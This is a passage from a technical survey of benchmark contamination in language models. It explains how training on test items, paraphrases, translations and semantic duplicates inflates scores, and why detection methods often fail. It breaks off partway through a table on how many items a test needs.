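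ConStat estimated that contamination had raised the public model Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K by 8.3 points, to 39.0%, with a 95% lower bound of 4.5 points. Some of that increase may not come from training on test items, because a developer can also raise the score by training on similar problems or by picking the version of a model that does best on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues count all such gains as contamination, but gains that involve no benchmark material are better called overfitting.

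If the reference models are also contaminated, the curve includes part of the inflation and δ is too low. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their 20 reference models against the others and removed Mistral 7B. Clean models that score nearly as high as the leading models of 2026 are also hard to find, and the curve is only an extrapolation above the highest reference score.

### Writing a new benchmark: GSM1k

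Researchers can also write new questions instead of altering old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K that people wrote without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Reviewers checked the problems, other people solved them independently, and the researchers discarded some so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

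Several checks suggested that GSM8K and GSM1k were equally hard. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two models whose training data was older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because they could solve very few of the problems.

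The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k. With sets of this size, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2 points for a model that scores near 50%, so chance could easily explain a gap of 2 or 3 points but is unlikely to explain one of 8. Phi-2 dropped by 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so memorization alone does not explain its GSM8K score.

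The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or the models may have become good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, the lack of a drop is evidence that a model's score is accurate, but the model may still have seen the problems in training.

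Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's drop in score with the average log-probability it gave to the text of GSM8K. Models that gave the text higher probabilities tended to drop further (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). However, the Llemma models gave it high probabilities and barely dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained with reinforcement learning on maths, dropped a lot even though it gave the text fairly low probabilities. It may have learned the solutions to GSM8K problems from the reward signal without being shown the problems themselves.

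New questions can enter training data once they are published. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first but committed to releasing it by June 2025, so a later model's score on it may be contaminated too. High scores also leave little to measure, because a model that solves 95% of new school maths problems cannot have gained more than about 5 points on GSM8K from exposure.

### Plotting accuracy against date

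When items carry publication dates, a tester can compare old and new ones within a single benchmark. The model may have trained on items from before its training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, but not on later ones. If exposure raised the score, accuracy should fall abruptly at the cutoff. A simple way to estimate the size of this step is to fit

accuracy(t) = a + bt + c × after(t)

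where t is the publication date and after(t) is 0 before the cutoff and 1 after it. The slope b allows for a gradual change in difficulty, and a clearly negative c suggests exposure.

A sudden change in difficulty would also produce a step in scores. Such changes can be large when a benchmark's makers update it. For example, the harder tasks in CursorBench 4.0 more than halved GPT-5.6 Luna's score. If a harder version came out near a model's training cutoff, the resulting drop in score would look like evidence of contamination.

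Comparing models with different cutoffs helps to separate the effect of exposure from that of added difficulty. Suppose model A's data ends in June 2024 and model B's in June 2025. On items from before June 2024, A scores 60% and B scores 70%. On items from the following year, A scores 48% and B scores 68%. Both models may have been exposed to the older items, but only B could have seen the newer ones. B's 2-point drop is therefore a rough measure of the added difficulty. The other 10 points of A's drop could be due to exposure to the older items, but also to A's knowledge being out of date. Outdated knowledge matters more for programming than for maths, because code changes, and it could explain some of the difference that Liang and colleagues found between old and newer GitHub issues.

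The cutoff is often uncertain. A developer may state one month for pretraining but use newer data in post-training. People also keep discussing a problem after it is published, so an older problem may appear in the training data many times, while a problem published a few weeks before the cutoff may appear once or not at all. Scores then decline gradually instead of dropping sharply at the cutoff, which is hard to distinguish from a decline caused by a change in difficulty.

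Many dated benchmarks are also small. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, with 30 problems each, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 10 points. Even a 15-point drop from one year to the next would be weak evidence of memorization.

Comparing whole benchmarks by age avoids some of these problems. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) compared seven recent models' performance on original items and on nine rewordings of each. It flagged a combination of model and language when the difference had a p-value below 0.05. It flagged 67.9% of combinations for PAWS-X and 45.5% for MGSM, both older benchmarks, but no more than 2% for four newer ones: MILU, INCLUDE, Global MMLU and MMMLU.

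This fits the idea that older benchmarks have had more time to enter training data. But the figure for PAWS-X may be too high, because its task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and rewording them could easily make that harder or even change the answer. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn more generally that the language model they used for rewording is better in some languages than in others, and that this difference can look like a difference in contamination.

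Problems that nobody had solved when the model was trained are the most extreme kind of new question, because there was no published answer to memorize. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a famous open problem in computer science. Such a proof is evidence of real capability, but it does not show that any particular benchmark score is not inflated.

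## Signatures after post-training, paraphrase and translation

Most tests of a model's token probabilities or recall depend on the exact wording of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark includes the question, "A train leaves Lyon at 9:40 and reaches Paris at 11:36. How many minutes does the journey take?" The training data contains only a reworded copy: "The 9:40 from Lyon gets into Paris at 11:36. How long is the trip in minutes?" Training on the copy makes "gets" more likely after "The 9:40 from Lyon", but that sequence never occurs in the benchmark, so the benchmark's text may become only slightly more predictable. Both versions have the same cities, times and answer (116), so a model that memorized the answer from the copy may well give it when given the original.

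Other tests have the same weakness. A model asked to complete a question will tend to use the wording of the copy it was trained on, which a tester would count as a failure.

### How much of the signal survives rewording

In August 2026, Shihab and colleagues measured this loss of signal. They continued training Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, for 400 steps on ordinary text mixed with 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with each item appearing four times. They held back another 200 SQuAD items for comparison. Separate runs used the exact text, a paraphrase, the same words in shuffled order, or only the answers. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and for each seed they also trained a clean model on the same background text without the SQuAD items.

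Exposed items should have a lower loss than held-out ones, but some of that gap may exist before any exposure. The researchers therefore subtracted the gap in the clean model:

signal = (gap in the contaminated model − gap in the clean model) / spread of the loss in the clean model

A signal of 1 means that exposure moved the average item by one standard deviation. The last column converts each signal into an approximate AUC for single items, assuming that losses follow a bell curve:

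| What the model trained on | Signal | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Answers only | −0.01 | 0.50 |

Subtracting the clean models' gap mattered most for the answers. Their raw signal was 0.19, but the clean models had the same gap, so this signal was not evidence of exposure.

The order of the first three rows was the same for all five seeds, but the doses were not matched, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A paraphrase had to keep the answer, share little wording with the original and pass two automatic checks of its meaning, and only 138 of the 200 did. If the average for paraphrases still included the other 62 items, their absence from training would by itself lower 1.01 to about 0.70, and rewording itself might have had almost no effect. Shihab and colleagues call the order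 a consistent pattern and do not claim that the form of the text caused it.

The zero for answers is based on how predictable the benchmark text was, not on how many questions the model got right. A model could memorize the answers and score higher without any effect on this measure.

### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In 2023, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark items raised its scores on the original items, according to Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. Yang and colleagues also found that n-gram searches miss many such reworded copies.

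In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, an open German–English model, disclosed that they had done the same thing by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team had built a dataset called QA-base from paraphrased training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, the hardest 198 of which form GPQA Diamond. It has no training split. All its questions are in one file, which carries the default label "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face. The team's software chose files by label, so it paraphrased the test questions and added German translations.

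QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for annealing, a late stage of pretraining in which developers lower the learning rate and use their best data. During that stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 questions. Its scores also rose by 9.0 points on MMLU's science and maths questions and by 18.3 points on HumanEval, so nothing about GPQA looked unusual to the developers.

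People outside the project discovered the problem because the team had published the questions in QA-base. The developers then traced the error through their own software. They describe the rise in the GPQA score as slow inflation that looks just like a real gain. Part of the rise may have been real, since the model was improving at other science questions. The team would have to repeat the annealing without the GPQA items to find out how much.

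Droste and colleagues instead withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated every model's average without them. They found the same error in three benchmarks they had not used for evaluation (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks). They removed all four from QA-base. They now check each dataset against a list of the data its creators intended for training, which would have prevented this mistake. They also search the final training data for n-grams from their benchmarks. This search alone would probably have missed many of the GPQA items, because they had all been paraphrased or translated.

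### Soft contamination

Reworded items can also enter training data without anyone copying a benchmark. For example, many programming tutorials explain how to reverse a string, and a benchmark may include the same task. Spiesberger and colleagues call texts with the same content in different words "semantic duplicates" and describe contamination by them as "soft".

To find such duplicates, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

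cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and it approaches 1 as the lists point in the same direction. They compared several benchmarks with the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, covering 1% of the pretraining text and all the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A Gemini model then judged whether the closest matches for two programming benchmarks were really duplicates.

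All 257 tasks in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. For the 468 competition problems in CodeForces, the researchers found duplicates of 28.4% when they checked only the closest passage to each problem, and of 77.5% when they checked the 100 closest. They expect a larger search to find more. They found none for MuSR's murder mysteries, which are long, artificial stories.

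The figures for MBPP may be too high. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP task. Over 257 tasks, that adds up to about a tenth of the training data, unless many passages count for several tasks. The judge could also label a passage a duplicate if it covered only part of a task, or more than the task, which makes duplicates easier to find.

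### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote most of the worked solutions for the training items. ZebraLogic, in the table below, is a set of logic puzzles. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Before | Training material | Half it trained on | Other half |
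|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | Exact items | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | 66.0 | New stories with similar logic | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Exact items | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Exact items | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, scores rose as much on the held-out half as on the half the model had trained on, which memorized answers can't explain. The model must have learned something that applies to MuSR mysteries in general, such as their usual structure or the way Opus reasons about them. Scores on True Detective, another mystery benchmark, hardly changed (28.3% before training, 27.7% to 29.8% after). Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the gains extend to other items of the same benchmark but not to other tests of the same ability.

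True Detective is not an ideal check, though, because it is very hard. Its creators described it as "undoable for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4", so a small model could have improved somewhat at mysteries without scoring any higher. In programming, by contrast, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did improve performance on a separate benchmark, raising the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%. The researchers suggest that these duplicates were varied enough to require some real generalization.

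The results for ZebraLogic and MBPP are also harder to interpret because the "other half" of each benchmark was not new to Olmo 3. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles were in the model's reinforcement learning data word for word, and every MBPP task had duplicates somewhere in its training data. MuSR's results are the cleanest of the three.

A common way to measure inflation is to compare a model's scores on exposed and unexposed items, but this underestimates inflation if exposure also helps with the unexposed items. In the MuSR experiment, comparing the two halves gives a benefit of 0.6 points on the exposed items, while comparing the score before and after training gives 21.9. Dekoninck and colleagues used a held-out half of each benchmark to check ConStat, so any benefit that spread to that half would have made their "true" inflation too low.

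In a second experiment with less contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 of them replaced by semantic duplicates of half of MuSR. The clean version scored 50.0%. The contaminated version scored 66.4% on the half whose duplicates it was trained on and 54.4% on the other half. The gain on the exposed half is fairly convincing, but the 4.4-point gain on the other half is about five questions. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the contaminated model did slightly worse than the clean one on the unexposed half.

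The dose was also only partly realistic, because it came from the duplicate rate for short Python exercises. The natural duplicate rate for MuSR appeared to be zero.

### Translated benchmarks

Translation changes nearly every token of a question. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the test questions of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MathQA into seven languages. They trained copies of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B on the translations, then tested them on the original English questions. Each copy was trained on one benchmark in one language for 36 passes, much heavier exposure than accidental contamination would normally cause.

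They also proposed a detector called choice confusion, which replaces wrong options with correct answers to other questions, as in the comparison by Park and colleagues. This makes a question much easier for a model that understands it, but a contaminated model may remember all the options as correct answers and get confused. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B on MMLU, in percent:

| Language of the training copy | Original options | Replaced wrong options | Difference |
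|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 63.8 | 90.1 | +26.3 |
| English | 98.0 | 81.0 | −17.0 |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 62.8 | −17.8 |
| Italian | 79.9 | 70.8 | −9.1 |
| French | 79.2 | 36.5 | −42.7 |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 52.7 | −18.4 |
| Korean | 68.1 | 47.1 | −21.0 |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 42.7 | −23.5 |
| German | 65.3 | 29.5 | −35.8 |

Scores on the original questions rose in every case, though only by 1.4 points for German. On MathQA, they rose from 42.0% to between 81.7% and 95.1%, probably because most of its answers are numbers, which look the same in every language. On ARC-Challenge, training on the Italian version raised LLaMA's score from 60.8% to 79.9%, but training on the Korean version lowered it to 46.2%. Yao and colleagues blame poor translations, which were generated by LLaMA3-8B itself.

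Tests based on wording missed nearly all of this contamination. The order test flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, with a p-value of 0.003. With 42 models, at least one p-value would be that low by luck about 12% of the time. Another test measured how accurately a model could reproduce a question's answer options. On MMLU, LLaMA scored 73.3% after training on the English text and between 2.3% and 4.8% after training on translations, while the clean model scored 10.0%. A tester who expected contamination to raise this score would have concluded that the models trained on translations were clean.

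Choice confusion did much better. In 41 of the 42 cases, the contaminated model gained less than the clean model, or lost points. The exception was LLaMA trained on German ARC-Challenge, whose score on the original questions had barely changed, so there was little inflation to detect.

The size of the drop nevertheless does not reliably indicate how much a score is inflated. Training on the German version of MMLU added 1.4 points to LLaMA's score but caused a drop of 35.8, while training on the Italian version added 16.1 and caused a drop of only 9.1. Heavy training may have damaged the models in ways largely unrelated to any particular question.

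The method is also less reliable when the tester has no clean copy of the same model. Yao and colleagues applied it to twelve public models and named Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because its score rose only from 23.8% to 25.0% with easier options. But guessing gives 25% on MMLU's four-option questions. A model that is only guessing can't benefit from easier options, and its score can hardly be inflated. They also suspected GLM4 on ARC-Challenge, where its score rose from 86.4% to 91.8%, though it had little room to gain more.

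### Agreement between languages

Abbas and colleagues used lighter exposure in their study of Arabic translations, which Min-K%++ had failed to detect. They trained their four models on English training questions plus 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test questions in Arabic. With all the translations, English MMLU scores rose from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B, from 33.2% to 43.1% for Llama 3.2 1B, from 22.0% to 28.4% for Gemma 3 1B, and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen3 1.7B. Each model improved with every increase in exposure.

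The results for XQuAD, a reading benchmark, were much less consistent. Mistral's XQuAD score fell from 0.302 to 0.114 at full exposure. XQuAD supplies the passage that contains the answer, so a memorized answer is less useful.

A recall test on MMLU worked for only one model, Llama. The test reorders a question's answer options, hides a wrong one, and asks the model for the hidden option. A model that responds with that option's original position may have memorized the question's layout. At 50% exposure, Llama did this 64.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Qwen stayed near chance, and Mistral hardly ever did it.

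Abbas and colleagues therefore proposed Translation-Aware Contamination Detection (TACD), which asks each question in English, Arabic and French and counts how often the model gives the same answer in all three. If the model guessed independently each time among four options, it would agree with itself in 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25%, of cases. These are the percentages of questions with full agreement:

| Model | No Arabic test items | 50% | 100% |
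|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.6 | 52.6 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.0 | 79.9 | 49.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.4 | 72.3 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9 | 31.0 | 30.5 |

Agreement across the three languages rose in every model, but this is weak evidence of memorized answers, because a model that always chose option A would also agree every time. Gemma may have developed a similar bias. At full exposure, it gave the same answer in all three languages for 85.1% of questions but scored only 28.4% in English. Mistral had the largest gain in score and the smallest rise in agreement.

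The clean models had also trained on less material, because the Arabic questions were added to a fixed English set, so some of the gains in both score and agreement could come from extra training. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and present TACD as a diagnostic, not as a test of whether a model was trained on the benchmark. Counting agreement only on wrong answers, after ruling out a preference for one answer letter, might be more informative, because correct answers should agree anyway.

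### Contamination during reinforcement learning

Post-training can weaken the traces of earlier exposure by changing what the model tends to write. Reinforcement learning during post-training can also expose a model to benchmark questions without making their wording more predictable, because each question is only the prompt for the model's own solutions. Measuring a question's perplexity could therefore miss the exposure, even if the model had practised the question many times.

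Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on the ZebraLogic benchmark after fine-tuning on examples, 28.4% after training on preferred answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning on data that included the benchmark's puzzles and their solutions. Spiesberger and colleagues think the last increase probably came from direct training on the benchmark. That is plausible, but the score rose more than twice as much during training on preferred answers, and the researchers found no copies of the puzzles in the data for that stage. Reinforcement learning on other problems could have produced some or all of the final 4.5-point increase.

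The wording of the question may carry no signal, so a tester can look at the model's answers instead. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) cites Dong and colleagues (2024) for using peaked output distributions as a sign of exposure. A distribution is peaked when repeated attempts at the same question produce nearly the same text. For example, if a tester asks for 20 solutions with some randomness in the choice of tokens and 16 are almost identical, the model may be reproducing a memorized solution. If it were working the problem out each time, the wording and the order of the steps would probably vary more.

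Easy questions also produce nearly identical answers, and reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more uniform even on questions it wasn't trained on. A fair test would compare the benchmark with new questions of similar difficulty and format, using the same model and the same amount of randomness. Even then, a model that learned only the final answer from a paraphrase might repeat that answer but explain it differently each time.

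Sun and colleagues try to separate easy questions from memorized ones by training several copies of a model on the same data in different orders. They expect all the copies to be confident about an easy question, because many training examples support the answer. They expect confidence in a memorized answer to vary more from copy to copy, because it depends on when the model saw that item. Hayes and colleagues had found that the order of the data could also change their verdicts on individual texts.

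Suppose five copies give the correct option of one question probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.55, 0.98 and 0.60. Their standard deviation σ is about 0.18. The method multiplies a high probability by

1 − 2σ

which is about 0.63 here, so the first copy's 0.95 becomes 0.60. If the five probabilities had all been between 0.93 and 0.96, σ would be about 0.01 and the correction would be negligible.

Sun and colleagues tested this on two models with 3 billion parameters, training each on half of a benchmark plus 110,000 other examples. The corrected probabilities were closer to an uncontaminated model's than those obtained by rewording the questions or reordering the options. The method doesn't need a clean model, but it requires repeating the contaminated training several times. An outsider can't do that for a commercial model, and it would be very expensive for the model's developer.

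According to work that Shihab and colleagues cite, models trained to write out long reasoning before answering are especially hard to test because they can show little detectable signal even after exposure to a benchmark.

### Where practice ends and contamination begins

Droste and colleagues consider including the GPQA questions a serious mistake but defend the rest of QA-base. They point out that paraphrasing a benchmark's training split is common and that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 used similar data. Benchmark authors publish training splits for people to train on, so using them is like practising with last year's exam rather than cheating by seeing this year's in advance.

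Spiesberger and colleagues object that such practice can still make a score misleading. In their MuSR experiment, a model gained about 21 points on questions it had never seen but did not improve on another mystery benchmark. Treating the new score as a measure of general reasoning would overestimate the model, even if it had trained only on legitimate practice material. The researchers suspect that much recent benchmark progress is of this kind, because larger training sets contain more problems that resemble the tests.

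Spiesberger and colleagues also give the opposing view that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training instead of hoping that models will generalize to unfamiliar ones. A programmer who needs a short Python function doesn't care whether the model has seen hundreds like it. The researchers accept this goal as valid, but they think developers who adopt it should say so, and they doubt that coverage can fully replace the ability to handle new kinds of problem.

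Yao and colleagues instead define contamination by its effect, as knowledge of the test data that does not generalize, however the model acquired it. This definition covers translations and paraphrases, which one based on matching text would miss. But the effect is hard to measure, which is also the drawback of calling harmless overlap "non-contamination". The developers of Soofi S, for example, know that the GPQA questions were in their training data but can't tell how much of the 11-point rise would carry over to new science questions.

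Yao and colleagues suggest that training on translated benchmarks could improve a model's abilities across languages, because LLaMA trained on French MMLU had the best average score over several language versions of MMLU. But those versions all contain the same questions, so the result may only show that memorized answers carry over from one language to another.

If contamination is defined by the source of the training material, training on a paraphrase or translation of a test question is contamination even if the score barely changes, while training on a training split or an independently written tutorial is practice. Practice can still make a comparison unfair if one model had much more of it than another, or if readers take the score as evidence of a broader ability. This may matter little for MBPP's everyday exercises, but it matters more for a benchmark such as MuSR, which people use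 to measure general reasoning.

Outsiders can apply this distinction only when developers publish their data, and few do. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated just because they could inspect its training data. If developers who publish their data get a worse reputation than those who keep it secret, fewer will publish it.

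## How often the tests are right and how much they can detect

Most of these tests did well in their inventors' own experiments, where the inventors knew the training data and had plenty of text. In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues tried three of them in conditions closer to a real audit. The tests were LLM Dataset Inference, which compares a benchmark with a control set; the variant by Zhao and colleagues, which generates its own control set; and CoDeC, which puts another item in the prompt. In each evaluation, the researchers applied one test to one model and one dataset, and knew whether the model had trained on that dataset. Across 25 models, 201 of the 335 evaluations (60%) gave the right answer.

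This is worse than it sounds, because in 220 of the 335 evaluations the model had not trained on the data. The last column of the table shows how a rule that always answered "not trained" would have done:

| Test | Evaluations | Correct | Correct if always "not trained" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 144 | 105 | 96 |
| Generated control set | 47 | 25 | 28 |
| CoDeC | 144 | 71 | 96 |
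| All three | 335 | 201 | 220 |

Such a rule would be useless because it never detects anything. LLM Dataset Inference, the best of the three tests, detected 23 of 48 exposed datasets and wrongly flagged 14 of 96 clean ones. CoDeC's total is low partly because the researchers counted its inconclusive scores (between 60% and 80%) as wrong.

### Why the three tests failed

LLM Dataset Inference worked well when the control set was fair. It was right in 28 of 32 evaluations of Pythia models, using 2,000 texts from each of four parts of the Pile. It erred only on web pages from Common Crawl, where it missed the exposure in all four models.

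The test did worse on OLMo 2, whose developers had used GSM8K's training questions in post-training but had not trained on MMLU or on DROP, a reading benchmark. It flagged the training splits of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test splits can differ in difficulty, style or construction, so that one is a poor control for the other. The same thing probably happened with PLLuM, a family of Polish models. The test flagged a set of alignment data for all 11 models, although eight of them had not trained on it. All 11 p-values round to 0.00, so a stricter threshold would hardly have helped.

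The test also missed many cases where specialised models had been trained on benchmark data. It did not detect training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of seven medical models, and it detected training on a second medical benchmark in only four of them.

The variant with a generated control set failed mainly because its generator had only 2,000 texts to learn from. A classifier could tell the generated endings from the real ones with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90, and adding the suspect model's scores barely raised the AUC. In the Pile evaluations, the test missed every exposed dataset and wrongly flagged unseen posts from Hacker News for all four models. When Zarzecki and colleagues used control sets that Zhao and colleagues had generated from much more text, the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but the test still never detected exposure to Common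 Crawl or Stack Exchange.

CoDeC could not distinguish a dataset's training split from its test split. On the Pile, it scored both splits above 80% every time. On GSM8K, it scored the training questions 86%, 56% and 17% for OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, although all three had trained on them. It scored the test questions, which none of the models had trained on, above 80% for the two smaller models and between 60% and 80% for the largest.

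Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models whose training data is unknown. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that LLM Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training questions, and it had lower CoDeC scores than the others. The researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on those questions. They may be right, but the evidence is weak given how often LLM Dataset Inference missed exposure and how low CoDeC's score was for the largest OLMo 2.

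The researchers ran the tests with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that published training data is still the best basis for claims that a benchmark is clean. They would use CoDeC only to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

### Errors in completion tests

The trial did not include tests that ask a model to complete a benchmark question. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often these tests give wrong results, using seven open models and 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME. Given the first 60% of each problem, the models never completed the rest exactly in 420 attempts. Given 80%, they did so in 8.6% of attempts, mostly because so little was left to guess. Some of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, but the rate was still 6.2% on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven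 models.

The number of missing words affects the completion rate even with the shorter prompt. Under a looser rule that also accepts close matches, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 31.5% of MATH-500 problems with at most eight words missing, but 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand therefore counted a completion only if models from other families typically failed on the same problem. This lowered Qwen's overall rate from 22.6% to 11.4% and Olmo 3's from 8.0% to 1.6%.

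Completion tests can also miss exposure that a model inherits. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model to make R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from the exposure without being able to recite the questions, or fine-tuning may have removed both the benefit and the ability to recite. Because of this result, Anand treats a negative completion test as weak evidence.

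### Tests that disagree

Tests that measure the same thing should rank models and benchmarks in a similar order. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, compared five tests on four models and eight benchmarks. The tests were Min-K% Prob, the order test, a completion test, a quiz with reworded items, and a new quiz on which item comes next in the benchmark file. The ten rank correlations between pairs of tests were all between −0.20 and 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers argue that the tests therefore cannot all be valid.

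Low correlations are weaker evidence against the tests if most of the benchmarks were clean, because the scores would then mostly reflect chance and differences in how the benchmarks are written. A second experiment avoids this problem. Samuel and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on between 25% and 100% of the items in several benchmarks, replacing the answers with worked solutions. They report that no test's results tracked the fraction of items the model had trained on. For example, the model's accuracy on the rewording quiz for GSM8K's training questions fell from 60% to 37% after it trained on a quarter of them.

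The Min-K% Prob values in their tables are positive, which log-probabilities cannot be, so they must have reversed the sign. The fall on every dataset, which they found surprising, therefore means that the text became more predictable, as one would expect. The fall was between 1.43 and 1.73 on the three splits with no exposure, between 1.72 and 1.75 where a quarter of the items were exposed, between 1.76 and 1.78 where half were, and 1.94 and 3.93 on the two fully exposed benchmarks. It seems to respond weakly to the exposed fraction, although most of the differences are small enough to be chance. An outsider could seldom use this measure, because it requires a copy of the model from before the exposure. The reversed sign probably also means that the highest of the ten correlations, between Min-K% Prob and the rewording quiz, shows that the two tests disagree.

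The order test had little chance of detecting memorization here because the researchers gave it only 100 items per benchmark and 25 shuffles to save computing time. Oren and colleagues had used far more items.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Tests can disagree because they rest on different assumptions. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers and identified eight assumptions:

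| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Exposed texts are more probable than unseen ones | Simple text is probable anyway |
| An exposed text is more probable than altered copies of it | The replacement words may just be rarer |
| An exposed text is more probable under the tested model than under another | The other model may have seen it too |
| A model can reproduce an exposed text | This usually takes repeated exposure |
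| Repeated answers vary less on exposed items | Multiple-choice answers vary little anyway |
| A model can produce a benchmark's items when given its name | Training may separate the items from the name |
| A model can fill in a hidden detail of an exposed item | Not tested |
| A model scores lower on altered versions of exposed items | Not tested |

Earlier papers and new experiments showed that the first six can fail. The last two have not passed any general test either. They are hard to check in general because they depend on how well the tester chooses the hidden detail or alters the items.

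Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions on randomly chosen texts from the training and test splits of the same datasets. On pretraining data, every measure performed close to chance. Results on fine-tuning data varied widely, even for a single model. BioMistral-NLU's perplexity on the first 200 tokens had an AUC of 0.994 on one medical dataset and 0.589 on another. On the first dataset, a measure of how often the correct token was among the model's top five guesses had an AUC of only 0.414, worse than chance, so a tester who had chosen that measure would have missed the exposure.

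When the seen and unseen texts came from different subject areas, the AUC depended mostly on which area was easier to predict. Fu and colleagues conclude that many of these measures show how well a model fits a kind of text, whether or not it has memorized the examples.

### The smallest exposed fraction a test can detect

A valid test can still miss contamination because it has too few items. Shihab and colleagues worked out how many it needs. They treat the audited items as a mixture in which a fraction α is exposed and the rest are clean. Suppose that some score, such as perplexity, averages μ₀ on clean items and μ₁ on exposed ones. Its average over the whole benchmark is then

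(1 − α)μ₀ + αμ₁ = μ₀ + α(μ₁ − μ₀)

so exposure shifts the average by α times the difference between the two kinds of item. Whether a tester can notice that shift depends on how much the score varies. Let σ be its standard deviation among clean items, and let e be the separation between exposed and clean items in those units:

e = |μ₁ − μ₀| / σ

An average over m independent items has a standard error of about σ/√m. Dividing the shift by this standard error gives

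α × e × √m

which is the number of standard errors by which exposure moves the average. A test with a 5% false-positive rate flags the benchmark when the average is more than 1.645 standard errors from its clean value, in the direction that suggests exposure. To cross that line 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be another 0.841 standard errors larger, or 2.486 in all. Setting α × e × √m equal to 2.486 gives the smallest exposed fraction that the test can detect with 80% power:

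α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

With e = 0.5 and 500 items, this is 2.486/(0.5 × 22.4), or 22%. For the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, it is 35%, or about 70 questions. If a developer trained on 40 of the 198 questions, the test would probably miss it.

The table gives the smallest detectable fraction for several values of e, along with the AUC for single items that each implies if the scores follow bell curves of equal width:

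| e | AUC | 198 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
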